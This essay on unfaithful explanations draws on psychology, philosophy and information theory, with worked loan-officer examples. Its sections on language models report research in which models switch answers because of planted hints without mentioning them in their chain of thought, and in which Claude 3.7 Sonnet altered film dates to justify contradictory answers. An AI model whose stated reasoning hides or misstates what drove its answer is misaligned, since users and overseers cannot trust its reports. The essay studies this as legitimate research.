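# Why an unfaithful explanation can still be informative about a decision

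## What is an unfaithful explanation, and what can a reader want from one?

An explanation of a decision is unfaithful when the reasons it gives are not the ones that produced the decision. Psychologists have long studied the unfaithful explanations people give for their own choices. Computer scientists now study the ones that language models, the systems behind chatbots, give for their answers. Much of this work treats unfaithfulness as a defect, and it often is one, but a reader may still learn something from a reason that did not produce the decision.

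Suppose a manager decides to give a job to an old friend because of their friendship, before opening any applications. Company rules require a written justification, so the manager then reads the friend's file and writes, accurately, that she has run a team of this size, that she knows the accounting software, and that her last employer speaks well of her.

The hire is the decision. The evidence is the facts available to the manager that bear on whether the hire is right, including the rejected candidates' files. The memo is a rationale, meaning the reasons stated in support of a decision, whether or not they produced it. The friendship is a hidden cause, meaning a factor that influenced the decision but is missing from the rationale. The memo is also post-hoc, because the manager wrote it after the decision. A post-hoc rationale can still be faithful. If the manager had chosen on experience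 and said so in a memo the next day, that memo would have been faithful.

### Faithful, plausible, informative

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that natural language processing researchers had tended to conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind a model's output. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. Both also apply to the explanations people give for their decisions. A rationale is faithful if its stated reasons are the ones that caused the decision. It is plausible if it convinces a reader, even if it is untrue or, like the manager's memo, unfaithful.

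Some software systems have a separate component that writes explanations, which developers train on explanations written by people. This training pushes the text towards what sounds right to people, but nothing ties it to what the rest of the system computed. Jacovi and Goldberg think this could be dangerous in a courtroom, where a judge might see a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistake the accompanying text for the model's reasoning. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) make a related point in *State over Tokens* about models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The text can set out a valid way to reach the answer even if the model reached it differently.

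Faithfulness comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies the process it describes, so there is nearly always a case where the two diverge. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for asking how faithful an explanation is in a given setting. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis that still uses their definition, describes validating faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

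The third property, informativeness, matters most to a reader. A rationale is informative if it should change the beliefs of someone who already knows the decision and understands how rationales come about. The reader must already know the decision because the company's board learns something about the friend from the hire alone, and only what the memo adds should count. The reader must also understand how rationales come about because a credulous reader may change their mind over anything. Here, that means knowing that managers write flattering memos about people they have already picked.

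A thoroughly unfaithful explanation can meet that standard. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words that mattered most to a model's answer. In fact, it highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer, yet people who see them make better decisions, because the sensible-looking highlights go with the correct answers. Jacovi and Goldberg rightly use the example to warn against measuring faithfulness by how well users perform. It also shows that an explanation can be unfaithful by design and still carry information about whether the answer is right. It doesn't show that real explanations carry such information, because the imaginary system needs the correct answers to choose its highlights. Experiments are needed to find out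 whether real explainers have access to anything similar.

### Three kinds of unfaithfulness, and lying

An explanation can misrepresent the causes of a decision by leaving one out, by citing a true consideration that did not affect the decision, or by stating something false. The three often occur together.

If the manager had weighed the friend's experience seriously and the friendship had only tipped the balance, a memo about experience alone would name a real cause but omit the decisive one. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to calling every such omission unfaithful. They argue that an explanation in ordinary language has to compress a complicated process, so a missing factor may show only that the explanation is incomplete. That seems right for minor factors. It is less persuasive when the decision would have gone the other way without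 the missing factor, because a reader who takes the stated reasons to be the causes will be wrong about what made the difference.

The philosopher Bortolotti (2017) gives examples of the other two kinds in *Stranger than Fiction*. Freya picks a nightgown because it is on her right, without realizing that its position influenced her, and explains that she chose it because it is softer. It is softer, so she is right about the nightgown and wrong only about why she chose it, as in the manager's memo. Roberto, faced with four identical pairs of stockings, also picks the pair on the right and explains that it was the brightest, which it was not. Someone who wants to know about the goods can check both remarks and will find that Freya's is true, but both remarks are wrong about why the two of them chose as they did.

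None of this has to involve lying. On the traditional definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets it out, a person lies by making a statement they believe to be false to someone else, with the intention that the other person believe it. Leaving out a cause is therefore no lie, since it involves no statement. Nor is a true statement that the speaker means to be misleading. The encyclopedia's example is Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She replies, truthfully, that Valentino has been ill for a fortnight. She had a date with him the night before. A manager who lists only true facts about a friend is in Mary's position, and crosses into lying on adding "and that is why I chose her". (Some philosophers prefer broader definitions, on which Mary lies too.)

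Roberto believes what he says, so he isn't lying. His explanation is a confabulation, the term philosophers and psychologists use for a sincere explanation that the relevant evidence does not support. Bortolotti also describes a company director who is influenced by a bias she has not noticed and hires Tim over Arya. The director says she chose Tim for his greater confidence and experience, though Arya matched him on both. She is honest, but that doesn't help a reader who wants to know why Arya was rejected.

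### How common it is

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives the classic evidence of unfaithful explanations in people. In one study, interviewers posing as consumer researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They favoured the far-right pair over the far-left pair by almost four to one. Position was the faithful explanation but an implausible one, and nobody mentioned it when asked for a reason. When the interviewers raised it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

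Nisbett and Wilson also draw on a 1931 experiment by the psychologist Norman Maier. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging as he walked by. They typically tied a weight to a cord and made a pendulum of it within 45 seconds. Even under persistent questioning, slightly fewer than a third reported that the swinging cord had helped. Some had also seen a useless clue earlier, and all of them credited that clue.

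Nisbett and Wilson propose that these people were judging what would plausibly cause such a choice, much as an outsider would, rather than reporting what had moved them. They cite a study in which women read a job applicant's file and rated her on four qualities. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers then estimated how each detail had affected their ratings. Their estimates correlated 0.94 with the true effects for intelligence, but -0.31, 0.14 and 0.11 for liking, sympathy and flexibility. Outsiders who had never seen the file, and guessed how such details would affect them, did about as well on every rating. So people can explain themselves correctly without having observed anything about their own thinking, if common beliefs about what matters happen to be right in that case.

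Nisbett and Wilson list several limits to these findings. They picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The factor under study was often one of several causes, so some people may have been right that another reason mattered more. Critics later reanalysed the job-applicant study and found evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasons.

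The best recent evidence that people can accurately report what drove their choices comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, who ran five studies with 1,144 participants in all. People chose 100 times between two homes or two films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers worked out the actual weights from the choices. On average, reported and actual weights correlated at 0.57 for films and at 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and the choosers were more accurate than observers who had seen all their choices. These results can be reconciled with the earlier findings because Morris and colleagues asked about attributes that anyone would recognise as a reason to prefer a home, while hardly anyone would think of the position of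 a pair of stockings as a reason to choose it. Unfaithful explanations are probably most common where the real cause is odd or embarrassing.

For language models, the question centres on the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its final answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that almost a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using the technique treat this text as a record of how the model works. The standard test of that reading is the planted hint, which Turpin and colleagues introduced in 2023. An experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that favours a different option from the one it chose. In one version, which *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reproduces, the user says they think the answer is, say, B, but are curious to hear the model's view. If the model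 switches to B, the hint is very likely the cause, since nothing else in the question has changed. The experimenter then checks whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Studies of this kind call a chain of thought faithful if it mentions the hint and unfaithful if it does not. This definition is narrower than the one above because it tests only whether one known cause is mentioned, and leaves open whether the stated reasons influenced the answer.

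Turpin and colleagues found that such hints shifted answers across a range of hard reasoning tasks, while the chains of thought did not mention them. Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2025 on models trained to reason at length, using six types of hint, including a user's opinion, a visual pattern and metadata containing the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it. These figures are dated, since both models are from early 2025. Young found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9% across twelve open-weight models.

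Some omissions from a chain of thought may be less serious than they look, because the model would mention the missing cause on another try. Zaman and Srivastava ran the test on three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that at least 80% of the chains of thought failed it. They then had the models answer each question many times. When the hint was a suggestion from a Stanford professor, one model had close to a 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts, although the other two stayed below 50%. When the hint was in metadata or a pattern of black squares, extra attempts made little difference, and the models hardly ever mentioned it.

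Models also produce unfaithful reasoning without planted hints. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Sometimes a model argued for "yes" both times. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this when comparing the release dates of two films, and gave one of the films different dates to support its answers. In other cases a model kept the facts the same but changed the standard of comparison, for instance from the area of a city proper to that of a larger region. One possible, more innocent explanation is that the wording of a question affects which facts a model recalls, and those facts then determine the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think rationalisation is more likely, partly because they could detect some of the bias inside the models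 before the reasoning began.

### What a reader may want to know

People read explanations for different purposes, and a flaw that makes an explanation useless for one purpose may be harmless for another. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contrasts a loan applicant with a scientist. The applicant wants to know what to change to get the loan, and loses out if the explanation lists something that makes no difference. The scientist, who is looking for leads in a model of how proteins interact, can weed out false leads and is more concerned about missing ones. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists other uses, including predicting later decisions, checking the explainer's understanding and assigning blame.

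For someone reading the manager's memo, there are five things worth asking:

- Is the conclusion right? The board wants to know whether the friend will be good at the job.
- What caused the decision? This is what a rejected candidate would want to find out.
- What will the decision-maker do in other cases? The next applicant may have the same experience and no friends in the company.
- How competent is the decision-maker? The memo may show whether the manager understands what the post requires.
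- Which considerations can the reader use? A manager elsewhere with a similar post to fill might not have thought of asking about the accounting software.

By definition, an unfaithful memo misreports what caused the decision, although a suspicious reader may still work out the cause from other signs. The definition leaves open whether the memo can help with the other four questions. Predictions seem the most likely to suffer, because the friendship that decided this hire may decide the next one, and an applicant who prepared by studying the memo would be trying to meet the wrong criteria. The board is better placed because it can check the friend's record, which is the same whether or not the manager cared about it. But the manager looked only for facts in the friend's favour, so the board has to ask how good a memo the same manager could have written about a friend who was bad at the job.

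## How can a reason that played no part in a decision carry information?

Suppose a manager hires a friend because of their friendship, then writes a memo justifying the hire. If the manager has to stick to the facts, a good memo is easier to write about a good candidate than about a bad one. For example, the manager can say that the friend has run a team only if she has. The memo is therefore informative about the friend's record, even though her record didn't decide the hire.

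The friend's ability had shaped her record, which then shaped the memo. The board can learn about her ability from the memo because of this link, which the friendship did not remove. Her ability will also affect how well she does the job, so the memo and her later performance have a common cause. Similarly, a falling barometer helps predict a storm without causing it, because falling air pressure is behind both the reading and the storm.

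The friendship did weaken the link, because the manager looked only for favourable facts. The link would have broken completely if the manager had written the memo without opening the file, knowing only about the hire.

*The Bottom Line*, an essay on rationalisation, is more pessimistic. In its example, one of two sealed boxes contains a diamond, and the owner of box B outbids the other owner to hire a clever arguer. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a sheet that box B contains the diamond, then fills in the signs that favour it, such as a blue stamp, and leaves out the rest. The essay argues that nothing written above that line can change how often the line is true, so the writing is evidence only of which owner bid more.

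That is correct about the conclusion, but the listed reasons can still carry information. Suppose box B holds the diamond in half of the cases where its owner hires the arguer, and blue stamps are more common on boxes with diamonds. Then box B holds the diamond more than half the time when the arguer can truthfully point to a stamp, and less than half the time when there is no stamp. The two still average out to half, but a buyer who can't see the boxes can learn from the list which kind of case this is. The essay is meant as a caution about one's own thinking, and it holds up well there, since finding reasons after making a decision does not improve the decision. But another person's reasons may contain facts the reader did not have.

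### A test that ignores causes

Information theory has a measure for what the board wants to know. Write S for the state, meaning the fact the reader cares about, R for the rationale and D for the decision. The conditional mutual information between state and rationale, given the decision, is

I(S; R | D) = H(S | D) − H(S | D, R)

H stands for uncertainty, measured in bits. A reader who thinks yes and no are equally likely answers to a question has one bit of uncertainty, and a reader who is certain has none. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains once the reader knows the decision, and the second is what remains once the reader has also read the rationale. The difference is how much the rationale reduces the reader's uncertainty on average, provided the reader understands how such rationales come about.

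The result is zero if, among cases with the same decision, each possible rationale has the same probability in every state. Otherwise it is positive, although a particular rationale can still leave a reader less sure than before. To judge one rationale, the reader needs its likelihood ratio, which is its probability if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

The formula depends only on how often states, rationales and decisions occur together. Whether R caused D does not enter into it.

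### A loan officer who always approves

Suppose a loan officer earns a commission on every loan and therefore approves everyone. Half of the applicants will repay. A reader who sees an approval still puts the chance of repayment at 0.5, so the approval carries no information about the applicant.

Each applicant's file contains four documents, such as a payslip and a landlord's reference. Each document is favourable with probability 0.7 if the applicant is good and 0.3 if the applicant is bad, independently of the other three. The officer reads the file and writes a memo that gives favourable documents as the reason for approval. The real reason is the commission, so every memo is unfaithful.

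A file can have exactly one favourable document in four ways, so a good applicant has such a file with probability 4 × 0.7 × 0.3³ = 0.0756, and a bad applicant with probability 4 × 0.3 × 0.7³ = 0.4116. Since good and bad applicants are equally common, an applicant with this file is good with probability 0.0756 / (0.0756 + 0.4116) = 0.155. The other rows follow in the same way.

| Favourable documents | Probability if good | Probability if bad | Chance the applicant is good |
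|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0081 | 0.2401 | 0.033 |
| 1 | 0.0756 | 0.4116 | 0.155 |
| 2 | 0.2646 | 0.2646 | 0.500 |
| 3 | 0.4116 | 0.0756 | 0.845 |
| 4 | 0.2401 | 0.0081 | 0.967 |

**The officer cites every favourable document.** If readers know that each file contains four documents, they can tell from the memo how many are favourable and use the last column. A memo that cites four documents is about 30 times as likely for a good applicant as for a bad one, and raises the chance that the applicant is good from 0.5 to 0.967. A memo that cites one lowers it to 0.155, even though the memo contains only praise, because readers can infer that the other three were unfavourable.

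The memo's value in bits is how much it reduces the reader's uncertainty, which starts at 1 bit. The remaining uncertainty is 0.21 bits after a memo that cites none or four, 0.62 after one or three, and 1 after two. The average, weighted by how often each memo occurs, is 0.62 bits, so the memo provides about 0.38 bits of information. Reading the whole file would provide no more, since only the number of favourable documents matters.

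**The officer cites at most one.** Suppose the form has room for one document. The officer picks a favourable one at random, or leaves the space blank if there is none. A good applicant has at least one favourable document with probability 1 − 0.3⁴ = 0.9919, and a bad applicant with probability 1 − 0.7⁴ = 0.7599. A citation therefore raises the chance that the applicant is good only slightly, from 0.5 to 0.9919 / (0.9919 + 0.7599) = 0.566. A blank form lowers it to 0.033, but only about 12% of forms are blank. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.876 × 0.987 + 0.124 × 0.207 = 0.89 bits, so the form provides about 0.11 bits of information.

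If the officer invents documents when needed, every memo cites four favourable documents, whatever is in the file. The memo is then equally likely for good and bad applicants, so the chance that the applicant is good stays at 0.5 and the memo gives 0 bits of information.

Even a little invention makes a memo that cites four documents much weaker evidence. Suppose the officer invents enough documents to reach four in one in ten of the files that fall short, and otherwise cites every favourable document honestly. The chance that an applicant with a four-document memo is good then falls from 0.967 to 0.747. Few bad applicants really have all four documents, so most of those whose memos cite four now have at least one invented document. The memo still carries 0.29 bits of information on average, because the reader can trust any memo that cites fewer than four.

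The rationale is equally unfaithful in all of these cases, because the officer gave every approval for the commission and not because of the documents. The cases differ in how much the evidence limits what the officer can write.

### The same words under different rules

The reader's calculations above use the rule the officer followed as well as the documents in the memo. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, on the website Read the Sequences, argues for this using a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, both equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips came up heads. The chance that the coin favours heads then depends on how the speaker chose which flips to report. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips, however they landed, the chance is 0.89. If the speaker reports every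 head, the other seven flips were tails and the chance is 0.06. If the speaker reports three heads picked at random whenever there are at least three, it is 0.59.

The information in the one-document form depends just as much on how the officer chooses the document. Suppose the officer cites the first favourable document in the file instead of choosing one at random. A memo citing the fourth document then shows that the first three were unfavourable, and the chance drops to 0.155. The form now carries 0.19 bits of information, up from 0.11, although the officer writes the same kind of sentence.

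A reader also has to know when the officer has finished. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What Evidence Filtered Evidence* points out that belief should rise with each point a clever arguer makes and drop when the arguer stops. If the officer cites every favourable document, a reader going through the memo line by line should move from 0.5 to 0.57 at the first document, 0.72 at the second, 0.89 at the third and 0.97 at the fourth. If the memo ends after two, the reader should fall back from 0.72 to 0.5. A single citation therefore counts heavily against an applicant in the full memo, but slightly in the applicant's favour on the short form, where the officer stopped because the space ran out.

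It also matters a great deal that the reader knows there are four documents. Suppose half of the files contain one document and half contain four, and the reader can't tell which kind this is. A memo that cites one favourable document then gives a chance of 0.52, compared with 0.155 if the reader knew the file held four. *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) finds that readers learn less when they can't verify how much the sender saw, though high-quality evidence makes up for part of the loss. It also finds that the sender's best strategy is roughly to pick a claim, possibly an inflated one, and present evidence in the proportions a reader would expect if the claim were true. An officer using this strategy would include an occasional unfavourable document to make the file look natural.

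### Would a self-interested officer play along?

If an officer can't invent documents and the reader knows there are four, the officer has good reason to cite every favourable one. Each extra citation raises the reader's estimate, and the reader can't tell an omitted document from an unfavourable one. So an officer who can't get away with lying has reason to write the most informative of the three memos, even without any goodwill towards the reader.

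Economists study this as a persuasion game. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) describes a game in which sellers give buyers verifiable information to influence the buyers' actions. Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) present a version by the economist Shin, in which a company's manager wants a high share price, is not allowed to lie, and might not know the company's value perfectly. The manager discloses all the good news and suppresses the bad. Investors expect this, so they discount what they hear, but they still learn from it.

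Short forms are a harder case because the officer must choose what to leave out. Fishman and Hagerty (1990) showed in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* that rules limiting this choice can make disclosures more informative. Suppose the bank requires the officer to report on the landlord's reference, good or bad, and nothing else. The chance becomes 0.7 or 0.3, and the form carries 0.12 bits, slightly more than the 0.11 it carried when the officer could pick any favourable document.

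Taking away the officer's choice does not always help the reader, though. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compared a random measurement with the highest of several, when the reader knows how many the sender chose from. If the measurement errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the reader does better with the highest measurement. The highest of several normal draws varies less than a single draw, so a real difference in quality stands out more clearly. With exponential errors, which have a long upper tail, the highest draw varies more and the reader does worse. A reader therefore can't assume that a selected fact is worth less than a random one.

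### Faithful reasons that add nothing

Now suppose the loan officer writes "I always approve" on every memo. This rationale is completely faithful, but it gives 0 bits of information about whether the applicant will repay, because the officer writes it for everyone. It would be very useful to someone asking what caused the approval or what the officer will do with the next file, but the unfaithful list of documents is better for judging this applicant.

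Faithful reasons can also add no information when the reader can already infer them from the decision. For example, a stricter officer might approve only when at least three documents are favourable, and give exactly that as the reason in the memos. The approval alone raises the chance that the applicant is good to 0.886, and a reader who knows the officer's rule learns nothing more from the memo.

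This is why the test holds the decision fixed. The strict officer's decisions, approvals and refusals together, carry about 0.28 of the 0.38 bits in the file, so even the most detailed memo can add only about 0.1. The decisions of the officer on commission carry no information, so a memo can add up to the full 0.38. The more a bias determines the decision, the more a rationale can add, as long as the evidence still constrains the rationale. The bank would still be better off with the strict officer, who turns away most of the bad applicants.

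### What the information is worth to someone with a choice to make

Bits measure what an ideal reader could learn. They are the right measure when the aim is, as the statistician Lindley put it in a paper that applied them to experiments, to gain knowledge rather than to reach decisions. Someone who has to act will care more about how much the information improves their choice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of information as the amount by which a signal would reduce a person's expected loss if they used it optimally. The two measures agree if the reader's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth, but they differ for most other payoffs.

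The decision also needs to stay fixed here. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) does this by taking the best expected payoff for someone who knows both the decisions and the new signal, and subtracting the best expected payoff for someone who knows only the decisions. This difference is the payoff counterpart of the conditional mutual information above.

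Three hypothetical reviewers can uphold or cancel the officer's approvals. An auditor scores 1 for each correct decision and 0 for each wrong one. A bank gains 1 from a good loan and loses 9 on a bad one, so it lends only if the chance of a good loan is above 0.9. A charity gains 9 from a good loan and loses 1 on a bad one, so it lends unless that chance is below 0.1. The table gives each reviewer's average gain per applicant from reading the memo.

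| What the officer writes | Bits | Auditor | Bank | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every favourable document | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| One favourable document of the officer's choice | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.08 |
| The landlord's reference, good or bad | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Four documents, invented if necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The one-document memo is informative but doesn't benefit the bank, because a citation raises the chance only to 0.566 and the bank would still refuse the loan. The charity does as well with one document as with the full list, because it would cancel a loan only if the memo had no favourable documents, and it can recognise that from either version.

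No reviewer does worse with the full list than with the one-document memo, because anyone who has the list could produce the memo by picking a document at random and discarding the rest. Statisticians call the result a garbling. A garbled signal can't be better than the original for anybody, since a person with the original could garble it themselves and act on the result. The converse is the harder half of the theorem, which goes back to Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*. As Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) state it in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, if one signal is at least as good as another for every possible set of payoffs and every starting belief, then the other must be a garbling of it.

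Many pairs of signals are not related in this way, and which one is better then depends on the reader. The auditor would rather have the landlord's reference than a document of the officer's choice, but the charity prefers the document. The reference carries slightly more bits, yet it is no use to the charity, so counting bits doesn't show which signal is better for a given reader. Rauh and colleagues construct a starker example, in which one signal carries about twice as many bits as another but earns its user an average of 3/8, compared with 1/2 for the other. Much of the extra information concerns a state in which the user's choice makes no difference.

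*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) considers explanations that a computer program generates from a model's input and its prediction. Any such explanation is a garbling of the two, so by Blackwell's theorem it adds nothing for an ideal reader who already has both. Likewise, a reader who had the loan officer's whole file and could weigh it perfectly would gain nothing from a memo based only on that file, whether or not the memo was faithful. An officer who had also met the applicant might still have something to add.

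So there are two ways for a rationale to help. It can pass on evidence the reader does not have, or it can help a reader who has the evidence but has not made full use of it. Guo and colleagues separate three quantities to keep track of this:

- The theoretical value is the most that anyone could gain from the available information. For the auditor it is 0.28, the value of the whole file.
- The complementary value is the part of this that people's own unaided decisions have not already captured.
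- The behavioural value is how much people actually improve when an experimenter gives them the explanation.

The behavioural value can be much lower than the other two. Every figure in the reviewers' table is for a reader who knows the officer's rule and calculates correctly, but real readers often misjudge how the evidence reached them. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment based on Di Tillio and colleagues' theory, in which some participants could select favourable samples and others had to evaluate the results. The selectors behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly.

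Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two earlier experiments in which people judged texts with help from an AI model. In one, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive. The explanations added almost nothing to what people had already worked out from the reviews, so it is unsurprising that they changed accuracy by only −2 to +1 percentage points. In the other, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they were bad at. Explanations that highlighted the words that mattered to the model raised accuracy by 10 points, and explanations that showed similar reviews raised it by 8.

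Highlighting random words raised it by 7. Random highlights carry no information about whether a review is fake, so the improvement can't have come from their content. They may have made people more willing to follow the model's prediction, or led them to read more carefully. Better decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation was informative. To test that, an experimenter needs to compare the explanation with one that carries no information.

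## Can an invented reason bring out knowledge the decision-maker could not state?

The loan officer had a file to quote from, but people make many decisions without one. For example, someone might turn back from a path without knowing why, then make up a reason when a friend asks. The psychologist Fiery Cushman thinks such a reason can still be right about the world, and that people may have evolved to invent reasons partly because they learn from doing so.

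Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, uses "rationalization" to mean working backwards from an action to beliefs and desires that would have made it sensible. People often then adopt the beliefs and desires they have made up. Psychologists usually regard this as a mistake, and it can look like one, as when people think a horse is more likely to win once they have bet on it.

### From an instinct to a belief

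Cushman starts from the fact that much of what people do comes from instinct, habit or social norms rather than reasoning. These actions tend to be useful even when nobody has thought about their consequences. Natural selection favoured helpful instincts, past rewards strengthened habits, and the norms people copy from each other were more likely to survive if they served people well. An action that comes from one of these sources is therefore evidence about the world.

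In Cushman's simplest example, an infant crawls to the edge of a drop and pulls back. The infant acts on instinct, without believing that heights are dangerous. If it then explains its action as though it had reasoned, it will conclude that heights are dangerous, or start wanting to avoid them. This explanation, which Cushman calls a useful fiction, is wrong about why the infant pulled back but right about heights.

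The instinct already protects the infant at the edge, but a belief also helps in situations that don't trigger the instinct. Cushman gives the example of a Fijian taboo against eating certain seafood, most of it toxic, while pregnant or nursing. A mother who obeys the taboo because everyone else does, and then decides that the seafood must be dangerous, can work out that she shouldn't give it to her baby or to sick people either.

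The psychologists Dahl and Waltzer dispute this example in a commentary published with the article. They point out that most of the mothers told interviewers the food was risky, so they had a reason for avoiding it. That corrects Cushman's description of the mothers, but it doesn't settle whether the belief or the avoidance came first. Mothers who had begun by copying others and rationalized later would have told the interviewers the same thing.

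### Inferring a goal from an action

Many false beliefs would also make an action sensible. Someone who instinctively recoils from a snake could conclude that snakes bite, or that they shoot crossbows. Cushman's answer is that rationalization resembles the way people work out each other's goals. Computer scientists have a version of this called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and learns which actions earn them. In the inverse problem, the program observes the actions and infers the rewards. For desires d, beliefs b and an action a, Cushman writes the inference as

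P(d, b | a) ∝ P(a | d, b) × P(d, b)

The left side is how probable the desires and beliefs are, given the action. The first term on the right is how likely someone with those desires and beliefs would be to act that way. The second is the prior, which is how probable the desires and beliefs were before anyone saw the action. A person who thought that snakes shot crossbows would certainly recoil, so only the prior can rule out that belief, on the grounds that animals can't use crossbows.

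The formula treats the action as the product of beliefs and desires, which is wrong for an instinct. Cushman argues that the inference still tends to work because the instinct evolved in response to real dangers that would have led a well-informed person to act the same way.

### What the reason adds to the action

So far, all the information has come from the action. A parent who sees the infant pull back can conclude that the drop is dangerous without hearing any explanation. Cushman himself notes that a mother in Fiji could learn about the seafood by explaining her own behaviour, or by watching other mothers and asking what they must believe. A reader who already knows the decision needs the rationale to add information that the decision doesn't provide.

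The data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, shows when there is nothing more to get. Suppose someone invents a rationale R from the decision D alone, perhaps choosing the wording at random. For any state of the world S, it follows that

I(S; R) ≤ I(S; D) and I(S; R | D) = 0

The first part means the rationale can't contain more information about the state than the decision does. The second means the rationale adds 0 bits for a reader who knows the decision, because whoever invented it worked from the decision alone.

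An invented reason can tell an ideal reader something new only if the person inventing it draws on information the reader lacks. Suppose that half of the fish that islanders avoid are poisonous, and a visitor sees an islander refuse one because everyone else does. If she would call any avoided fish poisonous, her saying so leaves the chance that this one is poisonous at 0.5. But suppose that, when asked to explain, she tries to remember someone who fell ill after eating the fish, and calls it poisonous only if she can. She can recall such a case for 60% of the poisonous fish and 10% of the harmless ones. If she calls this fish poisonous, the chance that it is rises to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86. Her reason is unfaithful in both cases, since neither poison nor illness played a part in her refusal.

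In Cushman's formula, the decision-maker's memories are part of the prior. When several explanations fit an action equally well, the prior alone determines which is most probable, so a rationalizer with relevant experience can give a better explanation than an observer could.

People may also know more about their own decision than an observer can see. Cushman describes a customer at a travel agency who feels drawn to Greece over Thailand and tries to explain why. The agent sees a single choice, but the customer can feel how strong the attraction is, and can also imagine Greece without the beaches, or Thailand with a shorter flight, and notice whether the feeling changes. Each imagined trip reveals a little more about the process behind the choice, even if the customer can't observe that process directly. Cushman compares rationalization to thought experiments in physics, in which people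 use their intuitive sense of how objects move to work out laws they couldn't state before. This is probably the most promising way for an invented reason to bring out unstated knowledge, because the data-processing inequality doesn't apply when the explanation draws on reactions the reader never saw.

An invented reason can also help a reader who has all the facts but hasn't worked out what follows from them. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, though the tempting answer is 10. The psychologist De Neys reports in his commentary that people who get such problems right often do so immediately but struggle to justify their answer until they have had time to think. The justification they then give is not how they reached the answer. Someone who said 10 cents can still use it to see their mistake, since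 a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20.

### Is this what rationalization is for?

The philosopher Quilty-Dunn objects that people rationalize mainly to protect their self-image as good and competent. He cites a study in which people who had just eaten beef jerky were less inclined to believe that cows have emotions than people who had eaten cashews. In another, men who watched a video about animal suffering in meat production became more convinced that eating meat is "necessary, normal, natural, and nice", and more committed to eating it. Having just eaten beef is no evidence about whether cows have emotions, so these beliefs did not come from unstated knowledge behind the action.

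Cushman replies by distinguishing two kinds of rationalization. The self-serving kind puts a person's behaviour in a good light and generally makes their reasoning worse. The self-benefitting kind extracts information from instincts, habits and norms, and generally improves their reasoning. Cushman accepts that the first kind exists but says that psychologists have mostly looked for bad effects. He compares rationalization to a chef's knife, which is useful for cooking even though it makes a fight worse.

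Cushman makes a similar reply to critics who think rationalization is too rare and weak to matter. In one experiment, researchers told people that they had subliminally chosen between two holiday destinations they had rated equally, when the researchers had really picked one at random. People's ratings of their supposed choice rose by less than a tenth of a point on a six-point scale. Cushman answers that a random choice offers little to learn from, so a sensible person would barely change their mind. That is a fair defence, but it also means that such experiments offer little direct support for the useful kind of rationalization. In their commentary, Saxe and Nettle suggest a better test. If Cushman is right, training people to rationalize should improve their later plans.

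The two kinds can also be hard for a reader to tell apart, because both can produce the same sentence. Someone who says that cows feel very little may say so because they have worked on a farm for years or because they ate beef for lunch.

Stanford, Thomas and Sarnecka (2020), in *Rationalization may improve predictability rather than accuracy*, offer a different account of what rationalization is for. They imagine a dog walker who takes the road instead of the river path because of impulses he can't identify, and decides that he must be afraid of the river. The next day the impulses are still there, and the new fear adds to them. His aversion is again stronger than his fear can explain, so he concludes that he must be even more afraid. By counting the same evidence every day, he eventually becomes terrified of the river without learning anything new about it.

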